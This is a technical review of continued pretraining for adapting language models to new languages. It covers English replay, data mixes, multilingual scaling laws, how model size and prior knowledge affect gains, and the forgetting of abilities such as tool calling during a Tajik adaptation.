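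If the trouble comes early, the model may need English only at the start. The researchers tried this, and also tried averaging the weights during training with no English at all:

| Question accuracy | English throughout | English in the first 10% of steps | No English, averaged weights | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 34.1% | 35.1% | 34.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 42.5% | 42.4% | 41.4% | 35.2% |
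| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 34.3% | 34.5% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 30.8% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 26.9% |

Both remedies worked about as well as including English throughout training, except in Indonesian. Including English only in the early steps also requires little English text. If English made up 20% of the text in those steps, it was only 2% of all the training text.

The averaging result is harder to interpret. For Basque, the published formula replaces the weights after every step with

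$$\theta_t = 0.92\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,\theta'_t$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the weights before the step and $\theta'_t$ for the weights after it. This keeps 8% of each change, which amounts to using a learning rate 12.5 times lower. Yet when the researchers simply lowered the learning rate tenfold, accuracy stayed at 27.4% and perplexity reached only 8.3. The formula may leave out part of what they did. LoRA also kept the weights close to their starting values and preserved most of the puzzle score (39.6%), but question accuracy was only 28.0%. Protecting old abilities is therefore not enough if the model doesn't also learn the language.

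Adding English does not always protect the model's existing abilities. In Arabic and Indonesian, even the models trained with English scored about 31% on the puzzles, no better than picking list items at random. The study tested only base models, and fine-tuning might have restored some of what the Basque-only models lost. Adding English may also matter less with newer models. It made almost no difference in the Chichewa experiments, which started from Gemma 3.

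Developers still include plenty of English, partly to protect the model's English, which training on Chinese alone had badly damaged in the LLaMA experiments. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes a mix of 60% Hebrew and 40% English. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) tested 55% English and 45% Indian languages over 120 billion tokens. Exam scores rose from 32.8% to 47.2% in Kannada, the weakest language at the start, but fell from 53.1% to 51.4% in Hindi, the strongest Indian language. English scores fell by 1.7 points, even though English made up more than half the text. For later training, the developers planned to give Telugu 16% of the Indian-language text and Hindi 12%.

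### Code, mathematics and translated documents

Small languages often lack text on many subjects, and other kinds of data might fill the gaps. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 African languages in *AfriqueLLM*. Their basic mix was about 23 billion tokens of ordinary text, of which 4.3 billion were in English, French, Portuguese and standard Arabic. They took at most about a billion tokens from any language and repeated the text of the smallest ones up to four times. This reduced the ratio of Afrikaans to Tswana from 58 to 1 in their sources to 3 to 1 in the training mix.

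They then added about two billion tokens of code and mathematics, 324 million tokens of documents that GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 of the languages, or 456 million tokens of paired sentences. Each cell gives the score for Gemma 3 4B and then for Gemma 3 12B:

| Training data | Translation | School math | Exam questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 / 52.5 | 9.3 / 24.1 | 33.6 / 48.2 | 34.8 / 39.8 |
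| Ordinary text | 62.7 / 65.8 | 10.7 / 23.8 | 35.4 / 46.7 | 40.8 / 45.2 |
| Text, code and math | 62.3 / not tested | 14.7 / not tested | 36.1 / not tested | 40.2 / not tested |
| Text, code, math and paired sentences | 63.2 / 65.9 | 14.3 / 27.8 | 35.2 / 48.5 | 40.1 / 42.5 |
| Text, code, math and translated documents | 63.2 / 66.2 | 14.8 / 30.9 | 35.9 / 48.5 | 39.9 / 44.6 |
| All of these | 63.3 / 65.8 | 13.4 / 29.6 | 36.7 / 48.3 | 40.4 / 43.3 |

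Ordinary text produced nearly all of the improvement in translation. The additions mainly raised the math scores. Ordinary text alone lowered the 12B model's exam scores, and the additions brought them back to their starting level.

Yu and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, but training on ordinary text alone gave the best results at both sizes on the inference test, which measures how well a model can determine whether one sentence follows from another. The translated documents also included math problems with worked solutions, so some of the gain in math may come from practice on similar problems.

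Yu and colleagues then gave the mix with translated documents to other base models. These are averages over seven African-language tests and over a similar set in English:

| Base model | African languages, before | African languages, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
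| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Qwen 3 8B started with the lowest score in African languages but finished slightly ahead of the larger Gemma 3 12B. This is consistent with the Finnish developers' view that English ability predicts success better than prior knowledge of the target language. It also casts some doubt on BYOL's choice of Gemma 3 over Qwen 3 for Chichewa, which is one of these 20 languages. However, BYOL had far less text, and prior knowledge of the language may help more when there is little text to train on.

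Qwen 3.5 4B covers more languages than Qwen 3 4B and started 14.5 points ahead in the African languages (46.0 to 31.5). After the same continued pretraining on 25 billion tokens of suitable text, the lead was 2.2 points (57.1 to 54.9). Some of the initial lead may have come from improvements other than the language mix, but the continued pretraining evidently made up for most of the difference.

Continued pretraining barely changed scores for African languages that were not in the training data. On tests in languages such as Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 32.3 before training and 32.0 after it. When the researchers added 30 more languages, including these, the score rose to 48.6, while the average for the original 20 languages stayed at 58.3.

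### Paired sentences and code on their own

Paired sentences made up less than 2% of the African mixes. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, tested what happens when they are the main training data. They trained 36 models from three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and Viking 7B, a Nordic model) and three groups of languages. The training data were either ordinary text or paired sentences, about 100 million tokens per group, with or without 50 million tokens of code. These are the results for Llama 3.1, with languages grouped by how much text they have:

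| Training data | Translation into English, high-resource | Topic labeling, high-resource | Topic labeling, medium | Topic labeling, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 76.6% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary text | 25.5 | 64.2% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Paired sentences | 7.5 | 71.4% | 64.1% | 62.9% |

Surprisingly, training on translations made the model much worse at translating. In one example, it translated an English sentence into Chinese, then wrote the label "Marathi:" and continued in Marathi. It had been trained on sentences with language labels in front, so it seems to have learned to follow one language with another. Cutting off the output at the next label might recover much of the lost translation score.

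Adding code to the ordinary text raised topic labeling accuracy from 64.2% to 68.5% in high-resource languages and from 52.5% to 62.8% in medium-resource ones. Both results are still below those of Llama 3.1 before continued pretraining, so the code mostly reduced the loss in accuracy. Li and colleagues think code acts as a scaffold for learning languages. A simpler explanation is that code works as replay, meaning a repeat of the kind of data the model already knew, since Llama 3.1 had already been trained on code and only one of the three language groups included any English.

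The same experiment tested an earlier proposal that training on "altruistic" languages helps related languages, training on "selfish" ones mainly improves those languages themselves, and training on "stagnant" ones does neither. Only three of the 36 models showed the pattern expected from their label. Training on languages labeled altruistic lowered accuracy in related languages in 10 of 12 cases. These results give developers little reason to choose training languages by these labels.

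Translations may be more useful as whole documents. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) tested placing each document next to its translation in the same training sequence, using models trained from scratch in English and either French or Swahili. Ordinary training afterwards improved the models' command of each language, and they were still better at using context in the other language than models that had only ordinary training.

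### How much replay is worth its cost?

With a fixed amount of training, replay takes the place of new text. If the model is to read all the new text as well, replay makes training longer. When a share $\alpha$ of each batch is old text, training takes

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

times as much computation as it would without replay. That is 1.33 times for 25% replay and 2 times for 50%.

A developer could spend the same computation on a larger model. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared the two options. They trained models of four sizes on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Each cell gives the final loss averaged over the three languages, and then how much the English loss rose while the model learned French and German:

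| Model size | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99M | 3.23 / 1.10 | 2.86 / 0.83 | 2.65 / 0.60 |
| 560M | 2.90 / 0.90 | 2.40 / 0.63 | 2.29 / 0.57 |
| 1.1B | 2.50 / 0.70 | 2.29 / 0.28 | 2.08 / 0.20 |
| 5.7B | 1.47 / 0.10 | 1.08 / 0.10 | 0.97 / 0.07 |

The 560M model with 25% replay ended with a lower loss than the 1.1B model without replay, using about two thirds of the computation. Raising replay from 25% to 50% multiplies the computation by 1.5. For the 1.1B model, this increase lowered the average loss from 2.29 to 2.08, but judging by the trend between the two largest models, a model 1.5 times as big with 25% replay would have reached about 1.90. Abbes and colleagues conclude that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that raising it to 50% is not.

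However, the average losses overstate the effect of replay. English was the first training language, so there was no earlier language to replay during that stage. Yet by the end of it, the 5.7B model already had an English loss of 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25% replay. Both losses then rose by 0.10, so at this size, replay's whole advantage in English existed before any forgetting could begin.

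The rise in English loss is a fairer measure. In the 560M and 1.1B models, the first 25% of replay reduced that rise much more than the next 25% did, which is stronger evidence for the same advice. The English-to-German experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also supports it, since 25% replay preserved most of the model's English performance and made its German only slightly worse.

Abbes and colleagues also tried moving the weights nine tenths of the way back to their earlier values every 500 batches. Combined with 25% replay, this lowered the 5.7B model's average loss from 1.08 to 0.91 with almost no extra computation. The method resembles the weight averaging in the Basque experiments.

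Mixing can also help a developer get more use out of scarce text. If a language has 500 million tokens and makes up 30% of a 30-billion-token run, the model reads each text 18 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found, in more than 2,000 training runs, that developers can usefully repeat scarce text 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with plentiful general text, much more than when a model trains on the scarce text alone.

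### Adjusting replay during training

A fixed share of replay can waste effort on material the model still remembers. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the share depend on what the model is forgetting. Their method gives every candidate text $x$ a score:

$$\rho(x) = \text{loss}_{\text{now}}(x) - \text{loss}_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

For new text, the reference is a copy of the model already trained on the new material, so the score estimates how much the model has left to learn. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. At each step, the method scores twice as many texts as it needs and trains on those with the highest scores.

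Suppose a German text has a loss of 2.4 now and 1.9 under its reference model, while an English text's loss has risen from 2.2 to 2.3. The German text scores 0.5 and the English one 0.1, so the German text is chosen first. Once the model has learned most of the German, English texts start to be chosen too.

One study adapted Nemotron and Qwen3.5 models to German and to legal text. Replay of earlier training data began at zero and reached 19–32% of the batch by the end. The method replayed more of the material that the model was forgetting fastest and less of what it remembered well, such as math textbooks.

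The gain over a well-chosen fixed share was modest. For Qwen3.5 9B in German, the general loss rose by 0.028 with the new method, 0.035 with 17% fixed replay and 0.419 without replay, while the German loss was almost the same in all three. A fixed share of 32% did better on question-answering and reasoning tests, where scores fell by 3.9 points instead of 6.1. The new method's main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to try several shares to find a good one.

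But the developer has to train the reference model first and score all the candidate texts. By the earlier estimate of training computation, scoring twice as many texts as the model trains on adds about two thirds to the total. However, a small model can select the texts for a large one. Thede and colleagues trained a 35B model on texts that a 4B model had selected, and the results were about as good as with 32% fixed replay.

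Starting with no replay seems to contradict the Basque experiments, where the damage occurred in the first steps. The difference is probably because these newer models already knew German well, so the change in their training data was mild. For a language that the base model has hardly seen, it would be safer to include English from the first step.

### Choosing shares for many languages

A developer training on many languages also has to decide how much of each to include, and the languages affect one another. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, introduced a method called CLIMB to predict these effects. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training text grows. For a model trained on language $i$ alone, with $D$ tokens, the law is

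$$L_i = \frac{B_i}{D^{\beta_i}} + E_i$$

where $B_i$, $\beta_i$ and $E_i$ are constants that the researchers estimate from training runs. In a mixed model, they replace $D$ with $D\,\tilde r_i$, where $\tilde r_i$ is the language's "effective share":

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{j\to i}\,r_j\Big)\big(1-e^{-\eta_i r_i}\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the language's actual share, and $\alpha_{j\to i}$ measures how much language $j$ helps it and can be negative. The last factor, controlled by $\eta_i$, determines how much of its own text a language needs before it benefits fully from the others.

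Suppose Arabic makes up 10% of a mix, $\alpha$ is 0.2 for every other language, and $\eta$ is 10. The effective share is 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.63, or about 21%. In a 100-billion-token mix, the 10 billion tokens of Arabic would then help as much as 21 billion tokens of Arabic alone. If the mix contained no Arabic, the formula would predict no benefit, which fits what happened to the African languages that Yu and colleagues left out.

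CLIMB chooses the shares in two steps. It first finds the balance of effective shares at which a little more text in any language would reduce the total loss by the same amount. It then searches for the actual shares that come close to this balance and make the effective shares as large as possible. Estimating the constants takes six training runs per language, or 96 for 16 languages.

For 16 languages, the formula explained 98% of the variation in loss, compared with 77% for a formula that ignored the languages' effects on each other. However, when Guo and colleagues trained 1.2B-parameter models on a trillion tokens with different language shares, CLIMB's shares gave an average score over 14 tests only about 1.3 points higher than equal shares did. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who can't do the extra runs.

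The best share for each language also changes with the amount of training. CLIMB gave more weight to simpler and less-resourced languages in short runs and to more complex ones in long runs. Longpre and colleagues note that a mix chosen with small models may not be the best one at a much larger scale. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also predicts the loss of a mix and finds the best one, using game theory.

Guo and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so their language proportions may not suit continued pretraining. An existing model has already gained much of the benefit English can bring to other languages, and more English mainly helps it retain what it has learned. The best mix for adapting a model would therefore depend on its earlier training data, which CLIMB's formula does not include.

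## How does the answer depend on model size and on what the model already knows?

Continued pretraining helps most when the base model knows little of what the new text can teach it. Larger models learn more from each token, but they usually know more at the start, so they often gain less. Among models of similar size, the gains vary widely with prior knowledge, so prior knowledge is a better-supported explanation for them than size. Size has a clearer effect on how many languages a model can hold and how long an adapted model stays ahead of one trained from scratch.

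### What a larger model gets from the same text

In 2024, researchers compared continued pretraining with training from scratch at 40 model sizes, from 50 million to 5.5 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on English and then Chinese, and another on Chinese alone. The models that started from English needed 25–50% less Chinese text to reach the same loss. At 5.5 billion parameters, the model that started from English reached the same loss after 70 billion tokens of Chinese as the other did after 110 billion. The benefit was greater for languages more similar to English, and it shrank as training went on.

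A common scaling law for training from scratch is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. For continued pretraining, the researchers changed the third term:

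$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta'} N^{\gamma}}$$

The estimated values are $\beta' = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.08$. The text term now also includes $N$, on the reasoning that a larger model stores more knowledge that can carry over from English. A larger model therefore makes better use of the same text. Doubling the parameters shrinks the text term as much as 32% more text would, since $2^{0.08/0.20} = 1.32$.

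The researchers conclude that, for a given amount of computation, continued pretraining works best with a larger model and less text than training from scratch. This holds at ordinary budgets, but a larger share of any increase in the budget should go into text than when training from scratch. With ten times the computation, their formula gives 2.4 times as many parameters and 4.1 times as much text for continued pretraining, compared with 2.7 and 3.7 times for training from scratch. These figures are only a rough guide, because the published constants are rounded and don't reproduce the comparison between 70 and 110 billion tokens. The calculation also leaves out the computation used for the English training, which someone else has usually already done.

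### The ATLAS formula

The study above followed one pair of languages at a time. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on web text in more than 400 languages. Their scaling law, ATLAS, keeps the three-part form but replaces the amount of text with an "effective" amount:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

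$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i}\tau_i\,S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the text in the target language. The sum covers a few other languages that get individual weights (three in the published fits), and the last term combines everything else. A weight $\tau$ of 0.1 means ten tokens of the other language help as much as one of the target language.

The function $S$ discounts repeated text. If a language has $U$ distinct tokens, then

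$$S(D) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D \le U \\ U\left[1 + \dfrac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right] & \text{if } D > U \end{cases}$$

The first pass over the text counts in full, and each further pass counts for less. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the value of further passes declines.

Hindi makes a useful example, because the collection contains only 7.9 billion distinct tokens of it. For models trained on Hindi alone, Longpre and colleagues estimated

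$$L \approx 0.52 + \frac{416}{N^{0.39}} + \frac{3072}{D^{0.39}}$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and that English has a weight of 0.1. Both values are invented for the example. The formula then predicts these losses:

| Training | Effective tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1B model, one pass over the Hindi text | 7.9 billion | 1.07 |
| 1B model, four passes | 20.2 billion | 0.94 |
| 1B model, four passes plus 50 billion tokens of English | 25.2 billion | 0.92 |
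| 2B model, four passes | 20.2 billion | 0.91 |

Four passes process 31.6 billion tokens but count as 20.2 billion. After four passes, doubling the model's size helps slightly more than adding the English text and takes less computation. If the English weight were 0.2, adding the English text would give the lower loss, 0.90, so the choice depends on how much the two languages help each other.

The ATLAS scaling law explained 98% of the variation in loss in multilingual training, compared with 64% for the standard scaling law. On language mixes left out of the fitting, giving three languages their own weights raised the figure from 66% to 82%. This suggests that loss depends on which other languages are in the mix as well as on their total amount of data.

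### Which languages help each other

To measure how much one language helps another, Longpre and colleagues trained 2B models on the target language alone and on an equal mix of two languages. The transfer score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2d_{\text{mono}} - d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}$$

where $d_{\text{mono}}$ is 42 billion tokens of the target language and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the total that the two-language model needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the score is 0 and the second language made no difference. If it needs 75.6 billion, the score is 0.2. If it needs 100.8 billion, the score is −0.4.

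In most pairs, the languages interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Help often went only one way. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return, although closely related pairs such as French and Spanish had nearly equal scores in both directions.

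The full table covers 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but the researchers measured only 80 to 90 combinations directly. They estimated the rest from how adapting a multilingual model to one language changed its loss on the others. The estimates agreed well with the measured scores (R² = 0.85), but the direct measurements involved just ten widely used languages. Results for other languages are therefore less certain, including the surprising finding that Hebrew was among the most helpful languages for 11 targets.

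Model size affected the scores more than training length did. As models grew, the scores of language pairs that interfered with each other moved closer to zero, and those of pairs that helped each other rose a little. English interfered with Chinese in these tests, but in the study of 40 model sizes, starting from an English model reduced the amount of Chinese text needed. The results may differ because a model trained on both languages at once has to keep both, while a model that moves on to Chinese can overwrite some of its English.

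### Room for more languages

A model of fixed size has to divide its capacity among its languages, so adding languages tends to make it worse at each of them. Longpre and colleagues describe this with a second formula, for $K$ languages in equal shares:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

The capacity term grows as languages are added, and only more parameters can reduce it. The text term shrinks slightly, because the model learns some of the same things from each language and so needs less text in each. This is why adding parameters offsets the penalty better than adding text per language. In the measured losses, too, enlarging the model reduced the penalty more than training it longer did.

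The total amount of text still has to rise, because each new language needs text of its own. To go from $K$ to $4K$ languages without losing quality, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text. A 2B model trained on 200 billion tokens in 10 languages would become a 2.8B model trained on 548 billion tokens in 40. Each language would get 13.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, and training would take 3.8 times as much computation. The formula assumes that every language has enough text to fill an equal share without repetition, but most small languages don't.

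### When training from scratch wins

A developer with a lot of text in one language might do better to train a new model than to adapt a multilingual one. Longpre and colleagues took models they had trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, trained them further on one language (which they call "finetuning"), and compared them with models trained from scratch on that language.

At 2B parameters, the adapted model was ahead at first. The new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't have an explanation for the differences between languages. They also estimated how the crossover changes with size:

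$$C \approx 1.1\times 10^{6}\,N^{1.65}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations at which the two options are equal. (The paper also prints a constant about nine times larger, which doesn't fit its token counts.) Dividing $C$ by $6N$ gives the equivalent number of tokens, which is about 84 billion for a 0.5B model, 206 billion for a 2B model and 508 billion for an 8B model. Adaptation therefore remains the better choice for longer as model size increases.

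Few languages have that much text. The collection contains 363 billion tokens of French but only 770 million of Swahili, so for low-resource languages the result clearly favors adaptation. The thresholds are less reliable, because they depend on the base model. In the English-to-German experiment described earlier, a 405M model that started from English was still ahead after 200 billion tokens of German, although the formula predicts a crossover at about 73 billion. A small model that has spread its capacity over 420 languages may be a worse starting point than one trained only on English.

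### Does switching to new text cost a larger model more?

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, modeled the loss at every step of continued pretraining, instead of only at the end. Their law has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + B\left(1-(1+E\,S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

$L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss the model would have had if it had kept training on the old kind of text. The second part is the effect of switching to new text. $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps since the switch, so it grows faster when the learning rate is high. The effect is 0 at the switch, when $S$ is 0, then changes quickly at first and gradually levels off at $B$. $B$ is positive for the loss on the old kind of text, which rises, and negative for the loss on the new kind, which falls.

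The researchers switched models of 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters from general web text to a collection of more specialized text, both in English. The effect of switching followed nearly the same curve at all three sizes and didn't depend on how long the model had trained beforehand. The effect was sharper when the new text was legal documents, which are less like ordinary web pages.

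The same decline in general ability would still be a bigger problem for a larger model. If a small and a large model both get worse by 0.1, the large one loses an improvement that took much more computation to achieve. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to losing general ability but adapt better to new material. They caution that they did not test models with 7B or 70B parameters.

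They didn't test a change of language either, and larger models seem to forget less when the language changes. In the replay experiments with English, French and German described earlier, the largest model forgot far less English than the smallest. Forgetting may therefore be constant across model sizes only for small models or for smaller changes in the training text.

According to the law, results also depend on whether the base model has been through the usual final drop in the learning rate, a factor separate from its size and knowledge. Models taken from before that drop reached a lower loss on the new text, so Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish such versions for others to adapt.

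### Nine models and one dialect

Loss formulas can't show whether a model has learned anything its users would notice. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, tested this with Québec French. They trained nine models with LoRA on 30 million tokens each, then asked them to pick the meaning of 4,633 regional expressions from ten options. These are the scores, out of 100, for training on formal text, which consisted of literature, encyclopedia articles and news:

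| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | 35.7 | +8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | 31.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | 32.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.7 | 34.1 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | 33.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.7 | 35.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 34.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.1 | 36.9 | −2.2 |

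The model with the lowest starting score gained by far the most, and the two with the highest starting scores got worse. Size alone doesn't explain these differences. CroissantLLM, Qwen 1.5B and Llama 1B are about the same size, but CroissantLLM started at least 4 points lower and gained at least 6.8 points more. Among the larger models, Qwen 7B improved, while Llama 8B, which started 2.2 points higher, got worse. Qwen 7B gained the same amount as Qwen 0.5B, although it is 14 times as large.

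However, the pattern depends heavily on CroissantLLM. The other eight changes all lie between −2.2 and +1.5. Besides its starting score, CroissantLLM differs from the other models because its developers built it to be bilingual in French and English. It may have learned Québec expressions quickly because it already knew standard French well.

Khan and colleagues also warn that their LoRA settings make only small updates to a model, so their results may understate how much continued pretraining can help larger and stronger models. Their peak learning rate was 0.00001, one thirtieth of the rate used for the 8B Finnish model. They did not train all the weights, so the declines at the top of the range don't show that strong models have nothing left to learn.

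### The kind of text and the amount

When Khan and colleagues trained the same nine models only on informal text, such as forum posts, comments and transcribed speech, eight got worse at Québec expressions. The average change was −4.0 points. All nine got better at standard French expressions, so a developer who tested only standard French would have thought the training had worked.

The researchers ran further tests on CroissantLLM. Some varied the balance of formal and informal text, and others removed one genre from the full collection while keeping the amount of training the same:

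| Training text | Tokens | Québec expressions | Québec perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 | 17.24 |
| Formal only | 30 million | 35.7 | 15.63 |
| Half formal, half informal | 30 million | 33.7 | 15.99 |
| Half formal, half informal | 60 million | 33.8 | 15.67 |
| Informal only | 30 million | 28.2 | 23.19 |
| Full collection | 30 million | 33.7 | 15.91 |
| Full collection without encyclopedia | 30 million | 33.8 | 16.32 |
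| Full collection without literature | 30 million | 28.3 | 10.46 |

Doubling the text added 0.1 points, while switching from the half-and-half mix to formal text added 2.0. Literature accounted for nearly all the gain. Removing it lowered the score by 5.4 points, while removing the encyclopedia, which is twice as large, did not lower it. Khan and colleagues suggest that older literary works contain the traditional expressions in the test. Forum text might have helped more on a test of current slang.

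The model trained without literature had the best perplexity in the table but the worst comprehension among the genre tests. The researchers attribute the better perplexity to the difficulty of predicting literary text, since removing it makes the prediction task easier. If literature was also removed from the held-out text, the perplexities of 10.46 and 15.91 were measured on different texts and can't be used to tell which model predicts Québec French better.

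The gains in regional expressions came with losses elsewhere. CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no questions about standard French passages fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text, and to 40.8 after training on the half-and-half mix. Replacing half of that mix with standard French raised the score to 50.1 without reducing the score on Québec expressions. But this replay of standard French lowered the score for judging film reviews from 50.8 to 43.1, so the average over four standard French tests hardly changed. At a 25% share, replay in French and English together worked as well as replay in French alone. The comprehension test has only 178 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

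### Opposite effects in Bashkir

Experiments with Bashkir had even less consistent results. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* tested continued pretraining on 46.9 million tokens of Bashkir text. Perplexity improved by 0.58 for Phi-3-mini (3.8B) and 0.33 for YandexGPT-5-Lite (8B), but worsened by 1.15 for Mistral 7B. Yet when the researchers then fine-tuned the models to sort documents into two classes, the earlier training helped Mistral the most, by 4.0 points.

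Model size can't explain whether perplexity improved, because it improved for the smallest and largest of the three models and got worse for the middle one. Prior training seems to matter more to the final quality. YandexGPT had trained on Russian, which uses nearly the same alphabet as Bashkir, and its tokenizer suits that alphabet. It sorted documents into 19 categories with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for Mistral, which is almost as large. The comparison can't separate the benefit of knowing Russian from that of the tokenizer. Tokenizers split Bashkir words into an average of 2.9 to 7.8 tokens, depending on the model tested.

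### Separating size from prior knowledge

Larger models usually know more to begin with, so comparing a small model with a large one from the same family can't separate the effect of size from that of prior knowledge. In the Finnish project, the 70B model gained much less than the 8B model, but it had also started 21 points higher.

*Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in hundreds of languages. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on much more text than Llama 2, were harder to improve. They were hardest to improve in high-resource languages and somewhat easier in low-resource ones, as one would expect if gains depend on how much the model still has to learn.

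Prior knowledge of the target language is only part of the explanation. In the experiments on 20 African languages, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B started with similar scores in those languages, but Qwen gained nearly twice as much from the same training. Qwen had started 10 points ahead in English, so general ability may have helped it learn. The 14B Qwen model gained slightly less than the 8B one, which is further evidence that size isn't the main cause.

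A model's existing knowledge therefore seems to have two opposite effects. Knowledge of the target language leaves less to gain, while general ability and knowledge of related languages make the rest easier to learn. CroissantLLM did badly on Québec expressions, so it had room to improve, and its heavy training on French put it in a good position to do so.

A larger model can be the better choice even if it gains less from continued pretraining, depending on what the developer needs. Larger models did better on Chinese exams without training on extra Chinese text, but on knowledge of the Basque Country, an 8B model trained on Basque text beat a 70B model without that training.

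## What abilities are lost along the way, and can they be recovered?

Continued pretraining and fine-tuning can both damage abilities the model already had, including its English, its general knowledge and its skill at following instructions or operating software. A short round of fine-tuning can restore a particular skill if the data include examples of it. General knowledge has been harder to restore in small models, but larger models have often lost little of it.

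### Tool calling in Tajik

In tool calling, a developer describes some functions to a model, and the model answers a request by writing a call that other software can run. If someone asks about the film *Interstellar*, the right output might be `movie_details.brief(title='Interstellar')`. Tool calling is a sensitive test of forgetting because a call in the wrong format fails even if the model understood the request.

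Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026), in *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, adapted a small model from the company Liquid AI to Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in the Cyrillic alphabet. Liquid AI had released the model as a base model, but it already made tool calls well in English. The adaptation had two stages, both with LoRA:

1. Continued pretraining made three passes over about 1.5 million Tajik documents, or 6.9 billion tokens in all, with no English replay.
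2. Fine-tuning made one pass over 176,532 examples. About 40% were tool-calling conversations machine-translated into Tajik, 35% were tool-calling conversations in English, and 25% were general instructions in Tajik.

The test had 145 requests that needed a tool call, in English and in machine-translated Tajik. An answer counted as correct only if every function, argument and value matched and the model added nothing.

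| Stage | English, strict | English, lenient | Tajik, strict | Tajik, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% | 76.6% | 20.7% | 31.7% |
| One pass over Tajik text | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Two passes | 0% | 10.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Three passes | 0% | no score | 0% | no score |
| After fine-tuning | 77.2% | 77.2% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

Strict scoring accepts only calls in the model's own format, which puts each call between two special markers. Lenient scoring also accepts correct calls in other common formats, such as JSON. Comparing the two scores shows how much of the failure came from losing the format and how much from losing the skill.

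After one pass over the Tajik text, only one of the model's English outputs contained the opening marker, but 107 contained something like a call in JSON. The strict English score had fallen by 76.6 points. About 35 of those points were lost only because of the format, as the model still made the right call in another form. The other 41 were lost on calls it no longer got right in any accepted form. After the second pass, the format accounted for only 10 points of the loss.

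Even the lenient scores don't prove that the skill was gone from the weights. A model just trained on web pages may continue a prompt as if it were another web page. A few solved examples in the prompt might have produced more correct calls, although training on Basque text alone had also damaged a model's ability to learn from such examples.

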